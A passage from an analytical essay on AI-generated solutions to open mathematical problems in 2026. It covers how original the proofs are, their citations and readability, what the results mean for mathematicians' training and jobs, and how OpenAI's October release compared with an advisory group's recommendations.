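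The collection is also less stable than a benchmark should be. Epoch AI has removed several problems, some because the checking program might have missed a correct answer and others because they weren't notable enough. It stopped displaying failed AI attempts in June. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Epoch AI's estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect system wouldn't score 100%.

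A more basic limitation is that a collection that requires a checkable object leaves out most open problems, which ask for a proof of a general statement. It therefore can't show whether AI is any good at them.

### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

The results announced from May to August could easily have suggested that AI was better at disproving conjectures than at proving them. The unit-distance result in May was a disproof. In July Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said Claude Fable 5 had found. OpenAI's August results included a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. A machine looking for a counterexample can try a great many constructions and needs only one that works, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

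The October release doesn't fit this explanation, because most of its results are general arguments. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. 机器之心 ran a rough text search of the abstracts and found about 50 families that mention a disproof or a counterexample, or 13%. The search misses abstracts that use other words, so 78 is probably closer.

Some of the counterexamples also needed a general argument. One of the Erdős conjectures that Astra disproved is about networks that are nearly two-colourable, meaning that you can make any piece with n nodes two-colourable by deleting at most f(n) connections. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grows. To refute this, Astra needed only one function f for which it fails. But it couldn't show that by searching through examples,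 because it had to prove that every network that meets the condition for that f, finite or infinite, needs at most three colours.

The share of counterexamples also depends on how many of the listed conjectures were false. A fairer test compares AI with people on similar problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) made this comparison in early December for the 300 most-discussed open problems. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results from the past decade.

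These samples are small. If AI had settled 60 of the 300, for example, the difference between a fifth and a quarter would be only three problems. The comparison therefore can't show that AI finds fewer counterexamples than people do, but it doesn't support the idea that AI depends on them.

### Thirty-two of the top hundred

djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them, so neither an AI company nor a language model decided which ones were important. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

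This count is the best available answer to the complaint about selection. OpenAI could have filled its list of 4,000 with easy problems, but it had no control over what mathematicians had been writing about for decades. The count also allows a comparison with what people had managed on the same problems, which a success rate does not.

Counting mentions is biased towards problems with a standard name and fields that publish a lot, and a problem can be famous without being especially hard. The total includes work from several companies and from people working closely with AI, so it doesn't measure the October model alone. It also depends on the proofs being right, and many of the October proofs had no certificate. But even if a third of the 32 turned out to be wrong, 21 would remain, more than five times the previous record for a full year.

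### The Riemann hypothesis and the permanent

Two of the most famous problems were solved in November. In September OpenAI had tried its internal model on every open Millennium problem, including the Riemann hypothesis, and solved only Navier–Stokes. In October it reached the line 7/8 on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge released his proof of the full hypothesis within seven weeks of that result, on 20 November, so 7/8 was not the limit of what AI could do.

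The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein confirmed both it and the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also confirmed a 76,000-line version from 25 November.

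Alpöge guided the approach, at least at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Epoch AI's September rules would probably classify the result as "human + AI". It shows what an excellent mathematician can do with an unreleased model, but not what the model would have done with one prompt and no mathematician. It also doesn't help resolve the dispute over success rates, because it is unclear how many other problems Anthropic was trying at the time.

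The other problem, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both combine products that take one number from each row and column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts some of them. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps, but nobody had found a similarly fast one for the permanent.

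VP ≠ VNP means that no such shortcut exists, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, and Herbst describes it as a warm-up for P versus NP in *167 Years, Then a Week* (2026). Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI followed with its own. Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both came with Lean versions. Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

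AI wrote both proofs, but it is less clear than with the Riemann hypothesis how much people steered the work. Two companies had proofs at almost the same time, so a lucky run is an unlikely explanation. But rumours travel quickly between these companies, as they did in the Navier–Stokes episode, and hearing that a problem has been solved can be a useful hint.

As with the Riemann hypothesis, the October release had contained a partial result. One way to calculate a permanent is to write it as the determinant of a larger table. Fortnow's October index lists a "cubic permanent–determinant lower bound", which means that for an n-by-n permanent, the size of the larger table must grow at least as fast as n³. The November theorem shows that no fixed power of n, such as n⁴ or n¹⁰⁰, is always large enough.

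## Are the proofs original?

A model can solve a famous problem using ideas already in the literature, so a long list of solved problems doesn't show how inventive it is. Mathematicians disagreed about this in October, partly because they meant different things by "original".

Some mathematicians used "original" to mean a new technique, such as a construction or an estimate that nobody had used before. Others also counted an unexpected combination of known techniques, as in the five-page proof about Thompson's group F, which applies a 1983 theorem about infinite-dimensional balls to a question about groups. The strictest standard is a new concept that other people can use on their own problems. For example, Évariste Galois used groups around 1830 to explain why no general formula solves certain polynomial equations, and physicists and chemists now use them to classify particles and crystals.

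### Sauer's trick

On the night of the release, Roman Sauer found his own work in two of the solutions. In Proofs and Prompts, he cited a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use repeatedly. One of his tricks is to replace a manifold (a space that, like the Earth's surface, looks flat from close up) with a layered object whose layers fit together just well enough for volumes to make sense. The construction comes from ergodic theory, the study of how moving systems behave on average over long periods.

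Sauer and Sabine Braun had recently used the trick in a paper about curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work in another. The trick and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which Sauer said "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned.

The technique was Sauer's, so he was impressed by the model's choice of where to use it. To make the same choice, a person would need to know the technique and understand two distant subjects well enough to see that it could be used in each. Few people do, and a model trained on most of the mathematical literature has an obvious advantage. But Sauer was writing within two days of the release. Since then, no specialist seems to have published a study of either proof, or to have applied the technique to a third problem because of them.

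### The code in the Unique Games proof

The Unique Games proof is more likely to contain a new technique. Computer scientists have often encoded the labels in proofs of this type with a table of bits called the long code, or a compressed version called the short code. Dana Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the model had used neither and had invented "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built recursively. Xie found no precedent for this code.

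The code may be new, but it looks less alien beside the earlier work that Xie describes, because specialists already knew the obstacle it gets around. In 2018 Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer proposed closing the same gap with more complicated algebraic tests, but they couldn't fit those tests together with the rest of a proof. The model kept the simpler test, which people already understood, and changed the noise. Most of the other parts come from human papers, including the 2018 theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra.

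Moshkovitz had trouble working out even what the code was supposed to guarantee. She asked Astra, which pieced together an answer from claims scattered through the paper. She also complained that the paper mentions earlier methods without explaining how they can work despite known impossibility results. If the code does get around those results, that could be the most original part of the proof.

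By early December no specialist seemed to have published a detailed study of this proof. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* cites OpenAI's manuscript, but a hardness result of that kind needs only the statement of the theorem, not the code. Moshkovitz still thought there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens". Aaronson had no doubt that mathematicians would do new things with the ideas in the October papers if they came to understand them.

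### Old tools and the zeta function

Specialists have studied the quasi-Riemann proof more closely than any other in the release. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. They quote one commentator's verdict on its originality, "nothing much", but also note that the paper proves a new sieve, a type of estimate number theorists use all the time.

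The number theorists who analyzed the proof agree that its ideas are old, but they are far more impressed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, and this one didn't. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had developed some of the techniques for a different problem, a nineteenth-century numerical puzzle. Dunn said in Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* that he hadn't expected to see them in this proof.

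Other parts of what the model needed had been in print for almost fifty years. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) traces the work on cubic theta functions back to a construction that Patterson published in 1977 and a paper he wrote with Heath-Brown in 1979.

Liu explains that the proof calculates a single average in two ways. One calculation uses the symmetry of the cubic theta function to show that the average is small. The other splits it into a main term and some leftovers. The main term contains 1/L, where L is the zeta function or one of its relatives. If the average and the leftovers are both small, the main term must be small too. But 1/L becomes infinite wherever L is zero, so L can't have a zero in the region where these estimates hold. Xie found no earlier use of this symmetry to control sums of the Möbius function, and rated the proof a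 combination "leaning new".

The proof is more original than "nothing much" suggests, though the phrase is a reasonable description of its ingredients. If the connection had been easy to see, one of the specialists who built the tools would probably have made it, given how much they stood to gain. Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker theorem.

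People have also reused the method. Liu only adjusted its parameters, but Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, moved it to a different number system, where Ji could use patterns related to fourth powers instead of the third powers in OpenAI's proof. This removes some troublesome terms, and Ji could also use a recent estimate where OpenAI's paper had to derive its own. The resulting proof is much shorter, but its bound is weaker. It still calculates one sum in two ways, so the basic idea doesn't depend on the original number system.

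Liu, like Ji, had help from AI, using OpenAI's Codex to draft and to search for better bounds, and Anthropic's Claude to audit the paper. All the known follow-ups also stay close to the original subject, the zeros of zeta and similar functions. In late October, Dunn and others were still trying to find out how far the method could go. Dunn believed that the companion manuscript, which reaches only 11/12, was correct. According to Xie, people had edited it, which may have made it easier to study.

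### Verdicts on 38 proofs

Xie graded the main ideas in 38 result families as new, a new combination, incremental or unclear. Xie doesn't give totals because many verdicts are mixed. By a rough count, one family is incremental, nine are only combinations, and the other 28 have at least one part that Xie calls new or close to new. The incremental one shows how to make a flowing liquid carry out any computation.

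These numbers probably overstate how much is new. "New" means only that an AI search found no precedent, and for some families the AI relied partly on existing knowledge without running a fresh search. Xie also chose the families because their problems were famous, so the other 334 may differ.

The most common pattern was applying an established theorem in an unfamiliar setting. One manuscript is about a conjecture of Chowla, which implies that knowing whether n has an even or odd number of prime factors doesn't help you guess the same thing about n + 1. The proof uses Mark Braverman's 2009 theorem that simple computer circuits can't distinguish truly random bits from bits that merely look random in small groups. The model used this to treat the remainders of certain integers as if they were independent.

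Xie didn't find a new foundational theory in the proofs on the scale of perfectoid spaces. Peter Scholze introduced these spaces about fifteen years ago to move hard problems into number systems where the problems are easier, and number theorists soon used them for many other purposes. One of the October manuscripts, on a conjecture of Serre about how geometric shapes intersect, uses perfectoid methods.

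Some smaller ideas in the release might still be useful elsewhere. Xie has used a lemma about circuits with three layers of AND and OR gates to show that circuits with any fixed number of layers need many gates for a certain task. The proof is due to appear in a separate paper.

### Missing and misleading citations

It is hard to tell whether an idea is new when a paper doesn't cite its source. Xie found several October manuscripts that don't cite closely related work. One is about charged particles moving near the speed of light. To bound the particles' energy, the model bounds the total force on each one over a short time interval, because bounding the force at each instant gives too weak an estimate. Christophe Cheverry and Slim Ibrahim used a related idea in 2025. OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning cites them six times, but the paper doesn't cite them.

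The same thing happened with a manuscript on spin glasses (a type of disordered magnet), whose reasoning summary mentions two earlier papers that the manuscript omits. In both cases, the earlier work came up in the model's reasoning before it finished, so the model may not have found the ideas independently. Most of the October results have no such summary, so a reader who notices a resemblance to earlier work can't tell whether the model copied an idea, partly recalled it or found it independently.

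The model's manuscripts sometimes credit competing work. One on Naimark's problem, a question about algebras of operators, acknowledges that a mathematician named Tanaka had posted the same existence theorem, with a sharper conclusion, on 22 September. But according to Xie, the proof of the new matrix multiplication record follows a template from a 2026 paper by Alman and Li without citing it. The central inequality in the model's proof still appears to be new.

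Irrelevant citations cause the opposite problem, because a reader who follows them may credit the wrong people or miss the new part. Moshkovitz found many of the citations in the Unique Games paper "irrelevant and confusing". Poor exposition can also hide an original idea. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that one of the August proofs spends pages on routine setup, then introduces the crucial step deep in the paper as if it were obvious. He says a paper like this would normally make him suspicious. Although he is a specialist, he wanted to hear from other experts who might find the calculations familiar.

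A proof usually looks more original than it is when a citation is missing, but it can also look less original than it is when its new idea is hard to find in the text. Nobody knows which happens more often in the October release. OpenAI could help by publishing the full reasoning, and specialists could add the missing references as they read.

### Is recombination enough?

Most mathematicians work by recombining known ideas. If Sauer's saying is right, even very good ones use only a few tricks, and it would be unfair to hold a model to a higher standard. Some combinations are also very productive.

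The unit-distance disproof from May is the best example so far. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a short version of the model's argument that people can follow. It traces the crucial ideas, "at least in retrospect", to work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, by Golod and Shafarevich, and by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. These ideas come from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Quanta Magazine reports that people used related techniques to solve other important problems within days, and substantially improved the original result within weeks.

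Critics can reply that the greatest advances in mathematics introduced new concepts. Combining existing ideas may settle one conjecture, but a new concept changes which questions mathematicians ask and can make whole families of old problems easy. On the evidence so far, the critics are right that the October release contains no concept comparable to groups or perfectoid spaces.

That is weak evidence that the model can't invent concepts, because OpenAI asked it to solve particular problems, and that task didn't call for building a theory around a proof once it was found. The quasi-Riemann proof also weakens the critics' case, since experts had expected that problem to require a new concept. Some other problems that seem to require a new concept may only need a connection that nobody has noticed.

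AI may already have done more than recombine existing ideas. In August, Claude increased the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros known to lie on the critical line. TechSpot reports that the number theorist James Maynard said the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. But a new idea for one problem doesn't always become a concept that mathematicians use elsewhere.

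The best evidence on originality would come from how people use the ideas in the October proofs over the next few years. Using the new code on a problem unrelated to unique games, or teaching it under a name of its own, would be much better evidence of originality than citations. Citation counts alone won't settle the question, because a paper can cite the Unique Games theorem without using anything from its proof. If people still cite the manuscripts only for their theorems after specialists have had time to digest the proofs, the critics will have a much stronger case.

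The proof that five colours aren't enough for the plane is a more immediate test. Mathematicians had often studied colourings in which every colour covers a region with a well-defined area, because these are easier to rule out, but they might have needed more colours than arbitrary colourings. According to Xie, the model proved that, for any number of colours, an arbitrary colouring exists exactly when there is one with well-defined areas that breaks the rule for at most a negligible share of pairs. Anyone who wants to show that six colours aren't enough can now work entirely with colourings that have well-defined areas.

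## Is solving open problems the same as doing mathematics?

Two days after the release, Nicholas Williams wrote on Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians had learnt a lot of new facts from it, but that "the end goal must always be human understanding". He added that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are. But he was sad that the ability to solve problems would no longer set a mathematician apart.

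The Fields medallists had made a similar point in their September statement. On this view, a proof that nobody can follow is unfinished, even if it has a Lean certificate. Others think a theorem is worth having whether or not anyone understands why it is true.

### When is a result finished?

Tao (2026) made the most detailed case for the first view in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, two months before the release. He started with the simplest possible goal, solving as many open problems as possible. Wrong proofs would count toward that goal, so he added checking. But a long proof might pass a computer check without anyone understanding it, so someone also has to explain it. Other mathematicians then have to absorb the explanation and use it in their own work. Finally, the result has to reach the textbooks, usually in a more general form and with a better proof.

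These stages used to go together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually understood the solution, gave talks about it and taught the method to students, so mathematicians could reward people for solving problems and the other stages would usually follow. AI speeds up solving and checking much more than the later stages. Tao expects a backlog of proofs that have been checked but haven't gone through those later stages, which he calls "proof indigestion".

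His rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. "A proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete," he writes, even if a computer has verified it. OpenAI named no human authors for the October manuscripts, so at release there was no author to give such a talk.

Mathematicians haven't always been this strict. They relied for decades on the classification of finite simple groups, though no single person had understood all of it. Tao could reply that specialists could together explain every part of it, which wasn't true of most of the October proofs.

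### Using a theorem without reading its proof

Aougab (2026) argues in *Navigating the AI crisis* that mathematics is by definition a human practice. The paper rejects the view that truth is all that matters, under which a society should divide its mathematics budget among people, computer models and planks of wood according to how much truth each can produce. Aougab's argument won't persuade anyone who defines mathematics differently.

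A more moderate version of the opposing view is easier to defend. People often need only the statement of a theorem. For example, *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* uses OpenAI's 7/8 theorem only once, to supply the starting value for a long calculation. Understanding the proof would not have changed that calculation. Liu, by contrast, wanted to move the line past 7/8 and had to work through the proof.

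Aaronson expects some of what mathematicians could do with the October ideas, once they understood them, to have practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI as well. AI can already do some of this work. *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner 2026), which appeared six days after the release, proves a theorem of the same kind for all number fields, a large class of number systems. Axiom Math's AxiomProver generated the proofs and verified them in Lean.

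If people want understanding only as a means to more theorems, the case for human understanding weakens as AI improves. The case is stronger if understanding is what people want from mathematics. Madore (2026) takes this position in *Letter to a worried student*, writing that solutions serve no purpose unless some humans understand them. That claim is hard to accept for a theorem that makes aircraft safer, but plausible for the October results. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of them, and a theorem without a use offers people little except an explanation.

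Some of the disagreement is only about timing. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Timothy Gowers and Scott Armstrong expected human understanding to follow the Navier–Stokes proof after a delay instead of preceding it. Levent Doğan asked why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. The essay replies that it doesn't assume this and asks only that mathematicians wait for the explanation before accepting the result.

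### Conjectures and theories

On the night of the release, Roman Sauer warned mathematicians against defining their real work as whatever AI can't do yet. If they narrow their focus to what now seem to be human qualities, he wrote, their role will keep shrinking. Recent history supports this. In February a mathematician could reasonably have said that AI solved small problems and people solved famous ones, but by October that was no longer true.

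Posing conjectures is the most obvious candidate for such a retreat. In July, Jacob Tsimerman predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, proposing new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) replies that the October proofs don't justify this prediction, even if they are correct. This reply is right, because OpenAI gave the model problems that people had already chosen. But for the same reason, the release isn't evidence that AI can't pose good problems. First Proof doesn't test this ability either, since it also asks for proofs of given statements.

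Some indirect evidence comes from the intermediate statements, or lemmas, that a long proof needs. The model had to come up with many that nobody had asked it to prove. Xie set out to extract such lemmas and constructions so that people could study and reuse them. Choosing a useful lemma is a little like posing a conjecture, but a lemma can be judged by whether it helps the proof, while the value of a good conjecture may take decades to become clear. No conjecture proposed by an AI seems to have become a research topic for mathematicians yet.

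There is also little evidence on whether AI can build theories. In August, The Washington Post reported that some researchers thought AI's results had not opened up significant new areas. Its example was the non-sofic group from OpenAI's August results, which bridged a gap between two earlier papers. The October release didn't contain a major new theory either. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) considers whether AI can create new problems, conjectures and fields, and finds no reason why it shouldn't, since solving open problems already takes creativity. This is a reasonable guess, but solving a problem gives much quicker feedback than founding a field.

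### Can AI explain a proof?

There is much more evidence about explanation, and it is mixed. Most of the October manuscripts explain their results poorly. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". *Primes between 8th powers?* says that most of the 722 papers are unreadable, but it dates from about a week after the release, when hardly anyone could have looked closely at most of them. It is safer to rely on Henry Wilton's impression, from a quick look, that the quality varied wildly.

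In August, Tao had described the usual faults of AI-written proofs. Their grammar is nearly perfect, but they often explain trivial steps at length and cover the new idea too quickly, and they tend to leave out the overview that would help a reader decide whether to continue.

He also worries about the opposite fault, writing that is too smooth. When a human author finds a step difficult, it often shows in an apology, a change of notation or an unusually careful lemma, so the reader knows where to slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled angrily with the papers of Jean Bourgain, a famously terse analyst, and learned from the struggle how Bourgain thought. An AI could make every step look equally easy, and the reader might finish the paper without learning much.

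Models seem to be better at answering questions than at writing papers. For example, Astra helped Dana Moshkovitz make sense of the code in the Unique Games paper. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking models to explain unfamiliar mathematics. When one produces a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, but their objections often save him time.

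AI can also write for beginners. A week after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Casey Dunn of Yale had Claude Fable 5.2 make Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), an interactive guide that starts with a sum you could do by hand. It explains clearly why a sum over all whole numbers equals a product over the primes. People have been explaining that fact since Euler, and a model can draw on all their attempts, but a new proof has no earlier explanations to learn from.

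First Proof may be a better measure. Its third round scores AI solutions on exposition and attribution as well as correctness, according to Harvard CMSA's *First Proof Batch 3* (2026).

### Reading the proofs

Wilton expected it to take months to check and digest the proofs of the 13 or more problems he cared about. At about 13 families per person, covering all 372 would take about 29 people like him. Mathematics has far more specialists than that, so they could read the whole release in a year or so if enough of them in the right fields wanted to. Rewriting the proofs for others would take more work than reading them.

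Mathematicians quickly began reading the proofs of the most famous results. The first paper about the Navier–Stokes construction, by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, appeared nine days after OpenAI's announcement, although *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* describes the early reading as closer to deciphering. By 19 October, 13 days after the release, Quanta Magazine had reported that human experts had unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. Specialists still don't seem to have done the same for the Unique Games proof.

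On 24 October, in *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) announced a public repository for improving OpenAI's papers and completing their citations. Anyone can contribute, including students and amateurs, and the organisers asked for volunteers to review particular subjects. The repository could help with the less famous results, which no one is rushing to explain.

The best example of successful digestion comes from outside the October release. Suppose you have some arrows, each of length at most 1, in a space with any number of dimensions, and you can reverse as many as you like before adding them up. In the early 1980s János Komlós conjectured that you can always keep the size of every coordinate of the total below some fixed number C, however many arrows and dimensions there are. Until this year, every known bound grew with the number of dimensions, though very slowly.

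This autumn, Guo, Fang and Lu prompted an AI system called Odin, which found a proof of the Komlós conjecture with C at about 7.5. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (Hollom, 2026) describes the thirty days that followed. Akbas and Sra used AI to lower C to about 6.9, and found a more general inequality that implies the conjecture and several other well-known results. Afonso Bandeira wrote up a simpler version of the first proof, and Karingula and Lovett found an elementary proof that avoids its heavy machinery. Odin also produced an efficient method for choosing which arrows to reverse, and Nikhil Bansal, who had worked on the problem for years, explained how it differed from earlier attempts.

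Hollom's own paper presents a version of the elementary proof three times, in increasing detail. The proof starts with a cloud of probability inside a box, with the cloud's centre at zero. Moving a fifth of the cloud by five times an arrow shifts the centre by one arrow. The proof first sets aside parts of the cloud that can move either way without leaving the box, then uses them to add or subtract the arrows one at a time. The cloud's final centre is the sum of the arrows, some of them reversed, and it lies inside the box because the whole cloud does.

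This version gives a C of about 31, more than four times the first bound. Akbas and Sra's paper is the better one to cite for someone who only wants to use the theorem, but Hollom's is better for a student who wants to know why it is true.

The proof of the Komlós conjecture had an advantage over most of the October results because it arrived alone, in a field where many people had worked on the problem and wanted to know the answer. The Riemann hypothesis had an even larger audience. Within about two weeks of its proof, Jack Thorne gave a talk on it that packed a Cambridge lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Few of the 372 families will draw a large audience.

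Mathematicians also get less reward for explaining a theorem than for proving it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing the theorem he considered his best in a remark on his last conference slide. He hoped a younger mathematician would write up the proof, but later realised that by claiming the result, he had removed the incentive for anyone to do so. OpenAI may have removed that incentive for hundreds of theorems at once, unless mathematicians start giving more credit for explanations.

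### Students and jobs

Students learn to do research by solving problems, usually starting with small ones, and AI can now solve many of these. Henry Bradford wrote on Proofs and Prompts that his greatest worry was the next generation. It takes years of effort to be able to contribute anything new, and he feared that bright young people would no longer have enough reason to make that effort. He wanted mathematicians to agree on a realistic way for a young scholar to get established.

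Many young mathematicians were already having doubts about staying in academic mathematics before the release. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs between 17 September and 8 October. Of the 266 who answered the question about staying in the field, 69.9% said they had become less likely to do so over the previous couple of months. Almost all the answers came in before 6 October, so few could reflect a reaction to the release. The survey spread through departments and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and it doesn't show how many will leave.

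One respondent's research group had agreed to work on a problem with little help from AI. The group showed its unfinished work to a visiting graduate student, who then privately sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof. Another respondent had written papers around proofs found by AI, and said the papers were good for their CV, "but I am not proud of them".

In *What should we tell our students?*, Lozano-Robledo (2026) fears losing "an entire generation of mathematicians". He quotes an undergraduate who asked whether there would still be room for people with passion who aren't the brightest in the field. He advises students to keep calm and carry on studying, though he admits that this is easier to say with a permanent job. Madore told his student that he couldn't promise anything.

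The most practical proposal for training came from a survey respondent who wants supervisors to keep giving students simple but tedious calculations. The respondent's first paper began with one that an older student needed done. AI could easily do that calculation now, but it gave the respondent a first project and a mentor for the rest of the PhD. Tao also favours tight limits on AI in training, because producing correct homework doesn't make someone a mathematician. Such limits would keep these exercises in training, but students would still have to find them worth doing when a machine could finish them in minutes.

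Tao wants mathematicians to be hired less for being first to prove something and more for explaining, refereeing and organising what others have proved. The survey respondent who wanted to keep small projects also suggested that journals require a video lecture by the author with every paper, which would be a simple way to enforce Tao's rule about talks. Another respondent expected that, without some such change, employers would demand dozens of papers that their authors don't fully understand. A third feared a contest between people who could afford the best models and people who couldn't. Of the 181 respondents who said how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62% used at least some of their own money.

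Better hiring criteria won't help if there are fewer jobs. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that funders may stop paying for human comprehension once machines can produce and check proofs. One survey respondent imagined an administrator choosing between a postdoc and AI tokens at a twentieth of the price, and did not trust the administrator to choose well. Departments had little time to work this out, because application deadlines for PhD and postdoc positions were already approaching when OpenAI released the proofs.

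## Should OpenAI have released the results as it did?

OpenAI had asked mathematicians how to publish its results. The advisory group AGMAI's reply, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, dated 29 September 2026, first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists can't use, which is how OpenAI had produced its results. It then gives advice for companies that continue anyway.

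In its October announcement, OpenAI argued that it had to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields faster. That is a good reason to test models, but a weaker one for testing them on famous open problems. First Proof tests models on questions whose answers are known but unpublished, which leaves the open problems for other people. But such a test can't show whether a model can solve a problem that no person has solved.

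The group wants companies to release results "as soon as possible" once they have them. This counts against the simplest criticism of OpenAI, that it should have kept the proofs to itself. Until OpenAI published them, mathematicians could have been spending their time on questions that were no longer open, and taking a year to polish the proofs would have made this problem much worse.

### What the advisory group asked for

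More than 600 people answered the group's request for feedback. The group wrote that a "clear plurality" supported its recommendations, meaning the largest share of the answers but not necessarily a majority.

The group wants a mathematician who fully understands a paper to post it as a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. It made separate recommendations for papers that nobody understands yet, which include almost all of the October release.

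The first was to search the literature and cite any earlier paper that introduced an idea in the proof, even if the model had found the idea independently. OpenAI fell short here, since Xie found several manuscripts that do not cite closely related work.

The group also asked companies to have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and no "wordy reasoning" or strange terminology. It accepted that models might not write as well as a good human author, but expected companies to do their best. OpenAI could probably have made its proofs easier to read. Aaronson reports that Astra, which OpenAI was already selling, helped Dana Moshkovitz make sense of the Unique Games paper on the night of the release.

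The second recommendation was to put the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with a permanent identifier for each paper and a record of every change. OpenAI logs its revisions, but in a GitHub repository that it controls. Two weeks before the release, Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, presented a possible independent host, a site where mathematicians could examine, correct and attribute AI proofs. He had been developing it for about a month, so it could hardly have been ready for 722 papers.

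The group also asked companies not to treat results as marketing. OpenAI's short October announcement was more restrained than its publicity in May. That month, the historian Rodrigo Ochigame complained to The New York Times about "a flashy promotional video" for the unit-distance result (quoted in New Savanna, 2026).

The third recommendation was a set of facts about every result. OpenAI supplied most of them for only a few results.

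| What the group wanted for each result | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | "Internal frontier model" in the announcement |
| Prompts | Ten results |
| Summary of the chain of thought | The same ten results |
| Time taken and estimated cost | Estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro, with no price |

The fourth recommendation was to formalize proofs as far as possible. Where this would take too long, the group asked only for a clear statement of what had and hadn't been formalized, so OpenAI didn't break the recommendation by releasing papers without Lean certificates. But readers couldn't always tell which results had one, because OpenAI's catalogue left out some of its Lean proofs. The group also wanted each Lean proof to come with a challenge file, a separate statement of the theorem that a program compares with the finished proof. This shows readers exactly which statement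 to check against the paper.

The fifth was to explain how the company had chosen its problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" the model had failed to solve. OpenAI gave only the total number of problems it had tried.

The group also wanted AI companies to pay for the work of understanding their results, but to let existing non-profit institutions choose the projects. OpenAI promised funding without saying who would choose. In September, it had withdrawn its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers there criticised the company, according to *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026). If a non-profit had already held the money, the event would have depended less on OpenAI's relationship with its hosts.

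Finally, the group called for fair access to the models. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, describes the aim as avoiding a hierarchy in world science between those who have the technology and those who don't. Capucci (2026) liked the recommendations, and understood the group to be saying that companies would help mathematics more by giving every mathematician access. OpenAI didn't offer that access in October.

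OpenAI followed part of the advice on disclosure, formalization and funding, but rejected the request that the group had put first. It had only a week between the recommendations and the release to fix 722 papers, though it had chosen the release date itself.

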